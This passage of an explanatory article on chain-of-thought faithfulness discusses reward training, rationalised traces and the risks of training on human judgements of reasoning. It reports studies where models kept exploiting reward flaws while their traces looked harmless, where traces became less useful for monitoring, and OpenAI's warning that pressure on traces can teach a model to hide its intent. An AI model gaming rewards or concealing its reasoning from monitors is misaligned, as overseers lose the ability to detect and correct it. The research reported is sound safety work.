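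Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time, rewarding only the answers. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points.

For many of the tasks, the model apparently didn't need a trace. Where both measures were low after training, training the model to answer directly scored about 5 points higher on average than training it to reason first. Where at least one measure was high, reasoning first was 18 points better. A low CIR may therefore just mean that the model had learned a shortcut, which is fine for accuracy but makes the trace useless as an explanation.

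The researchers then chose eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero. Before rewarding the model's answers, they trained it to imitate a few traces by o3-mini, a stronger model they had asked to explain its steps as if teaching a student. The table shows approximate values at the end of training.

| Traces imitated first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
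| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without the traces to between 50 and 63% with the larger sets. A model wrote these traces, so the experiment doesn't test human feedback directly. But it suggests that a few dozen good examples can affect whether a model uses its reasoning, at least in a small model on tasks where it had no useful method of its own. DeepSeek also trained R1 on example traces first, then with rewards for answers.

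Adding CIR or SR to the reward worked too, without any example traces. Rewarding one usually raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, also found that the effect of rewarding answers depends heavily on the training data. Traces sometimes became more informative, but mainly because the model gave less varied responses and paid more attention to the question. Greater reliance on the trace was not the main cause.

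### Traces written backwards from the answer

A trace can be correct in every line and still be a rationalisation, a justification for an answer the writer already had. Developers sometimes produce such traces on purpose. They have many questions with good answers but no worked reasoning, so they give a model each question with its answer and ask it to write the steps in between. For the egg problem, the model could write 16 − 3 = 13 and 13 × 2 = 26, the same steps it might write if it had solved the problem from scratch.

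Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the known answer shapes these traces. They counted how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the trace, compared the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without access to the answer, and measured how much the finished trace made the answer easier to predict. The table gives their scaled scores, where a lower score means less dependence on the answer.

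| Instruction to the model | Answer's words in the trace | Influence on each token | Answer predictable from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that leads to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| The same, without revealing the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Write an abstract outline first, then the reasoning | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few telltale words, but the answer influenced the choice of tokens more than before. Peng and colleagues compare the model to a person told not to think of a white bear, because it has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. This explanation is plausible, but the scores show only that the influence grew, not why. The outline worked better, perhaps because it gave the model something else to follow. It contained entries such as "calculate the ratio" but was supposed to leave out the results.

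Models that learned from rationalised traces got worse at hard problems. Qwen3-8B scored 70% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition before this training and 33.3% after it. It scored 44.2% when trained instead on traces from a model specially trained to use outlines. Much of the drop probably came from the training questions, which were ordinary chat requests with little advanced mathematics. The 11-point difference between the two kinds of trace is better evidence against rationalisation than the overall drop, though it is only about three questions on a 30-question exam.

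A person who repairs a trace while looking at the answer key may also be working backwards from the answer. The study didn't test whether this happens, but if it does, the repaired trace would be a poor guide to how the model had been reasoning.

### Should developers train on people's judgements of traces?

Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that process feedback is safer than outcome feedback because rewarding each step encourages a model to follow reasoning that people endorse, which should make its traces easier to interpret. Outcome feedback rewards only the result, so a model may learn to reach it in ways nobody wanted. But their experiments don't test this argument, because they used the step labels in PRM800K only to choose among solutions.

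Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warn that a trace may reflect the model's decisions less faithfully once training rewards valid steps, a certain style or inoffensive wording as well as answers. When training rewards only answers, the trace serves only to help reach them, so there is little pressure to make it look good. Human feedback could also make traces less faithful even if developers never score them, because raters who see a trace while judging an answer may let their opinion of the trace influence the rating the model learns from.

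Some evidence supports the warning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites earlier work in which developers penalised bad reasoning in traces during training. The models kept exploiting flaws in the reward, but their traces looked harmless. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) trained models on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of different personas. The models' traces became less useful for monitoring, even though they were not trained to hide anything. Developers who have people rewrite traces in a friendlier style should probably take this result seriously.

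These studies don't show that rewarding correct steps does the same damage. Restyling changes how reasoning sounds, while labelers are supposed to judge whether each step is right. In Yu's experiment, imitating clear explanations made the model depend on its trace more. The danger is greater when labelers can't tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning, because the model then gets the same reward for both.

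Whether an approved trace shows how the model reached its answer probably also depends on whether the model needs the trace. If the model can't solve a problem without writing the steps down, rewarding sound steps should change how it solves the problem. If it can already get the answer, 26, without the steps, the same reward can train it to write 16 − 3 = 13 without using that result. Lightman's argument is therefore more convincing for hard problems, but their steps are also harder for people to judge.

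Developers' public statements mostly favour leaving traces alone, with exceptions:

- The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry group, recommends that developers prefer not to train traces to "look nice", all else being equal. It accepts that process feedback might turn out to be worth some loss of transparency. Korbak and colleagues make a similar exception.
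- OpenAI advised against strong optimisation pressure on the traces of its most advanced models in March 2025, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. It said such pressure could improve performance in the short run but also teach a model to hide its intent.
- Google DeepMind's team has developed a framework for working out when developers can train on traces without making them much harder to understand, according to Shah and Farquhar.

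Keeping traces out of the reward is also difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time before Anthropic itself reported it.

When a user edits a trace while using the model, the model doesn't learn to write what that user likes unless the developer collects such edits and trains on them. Replacing 16 × 2 = 32 with 16 − 3 = 13, for example, changes only the input for one answer. But the edited trace is partly the user's own work, so it can't show how the model reached its original answer.
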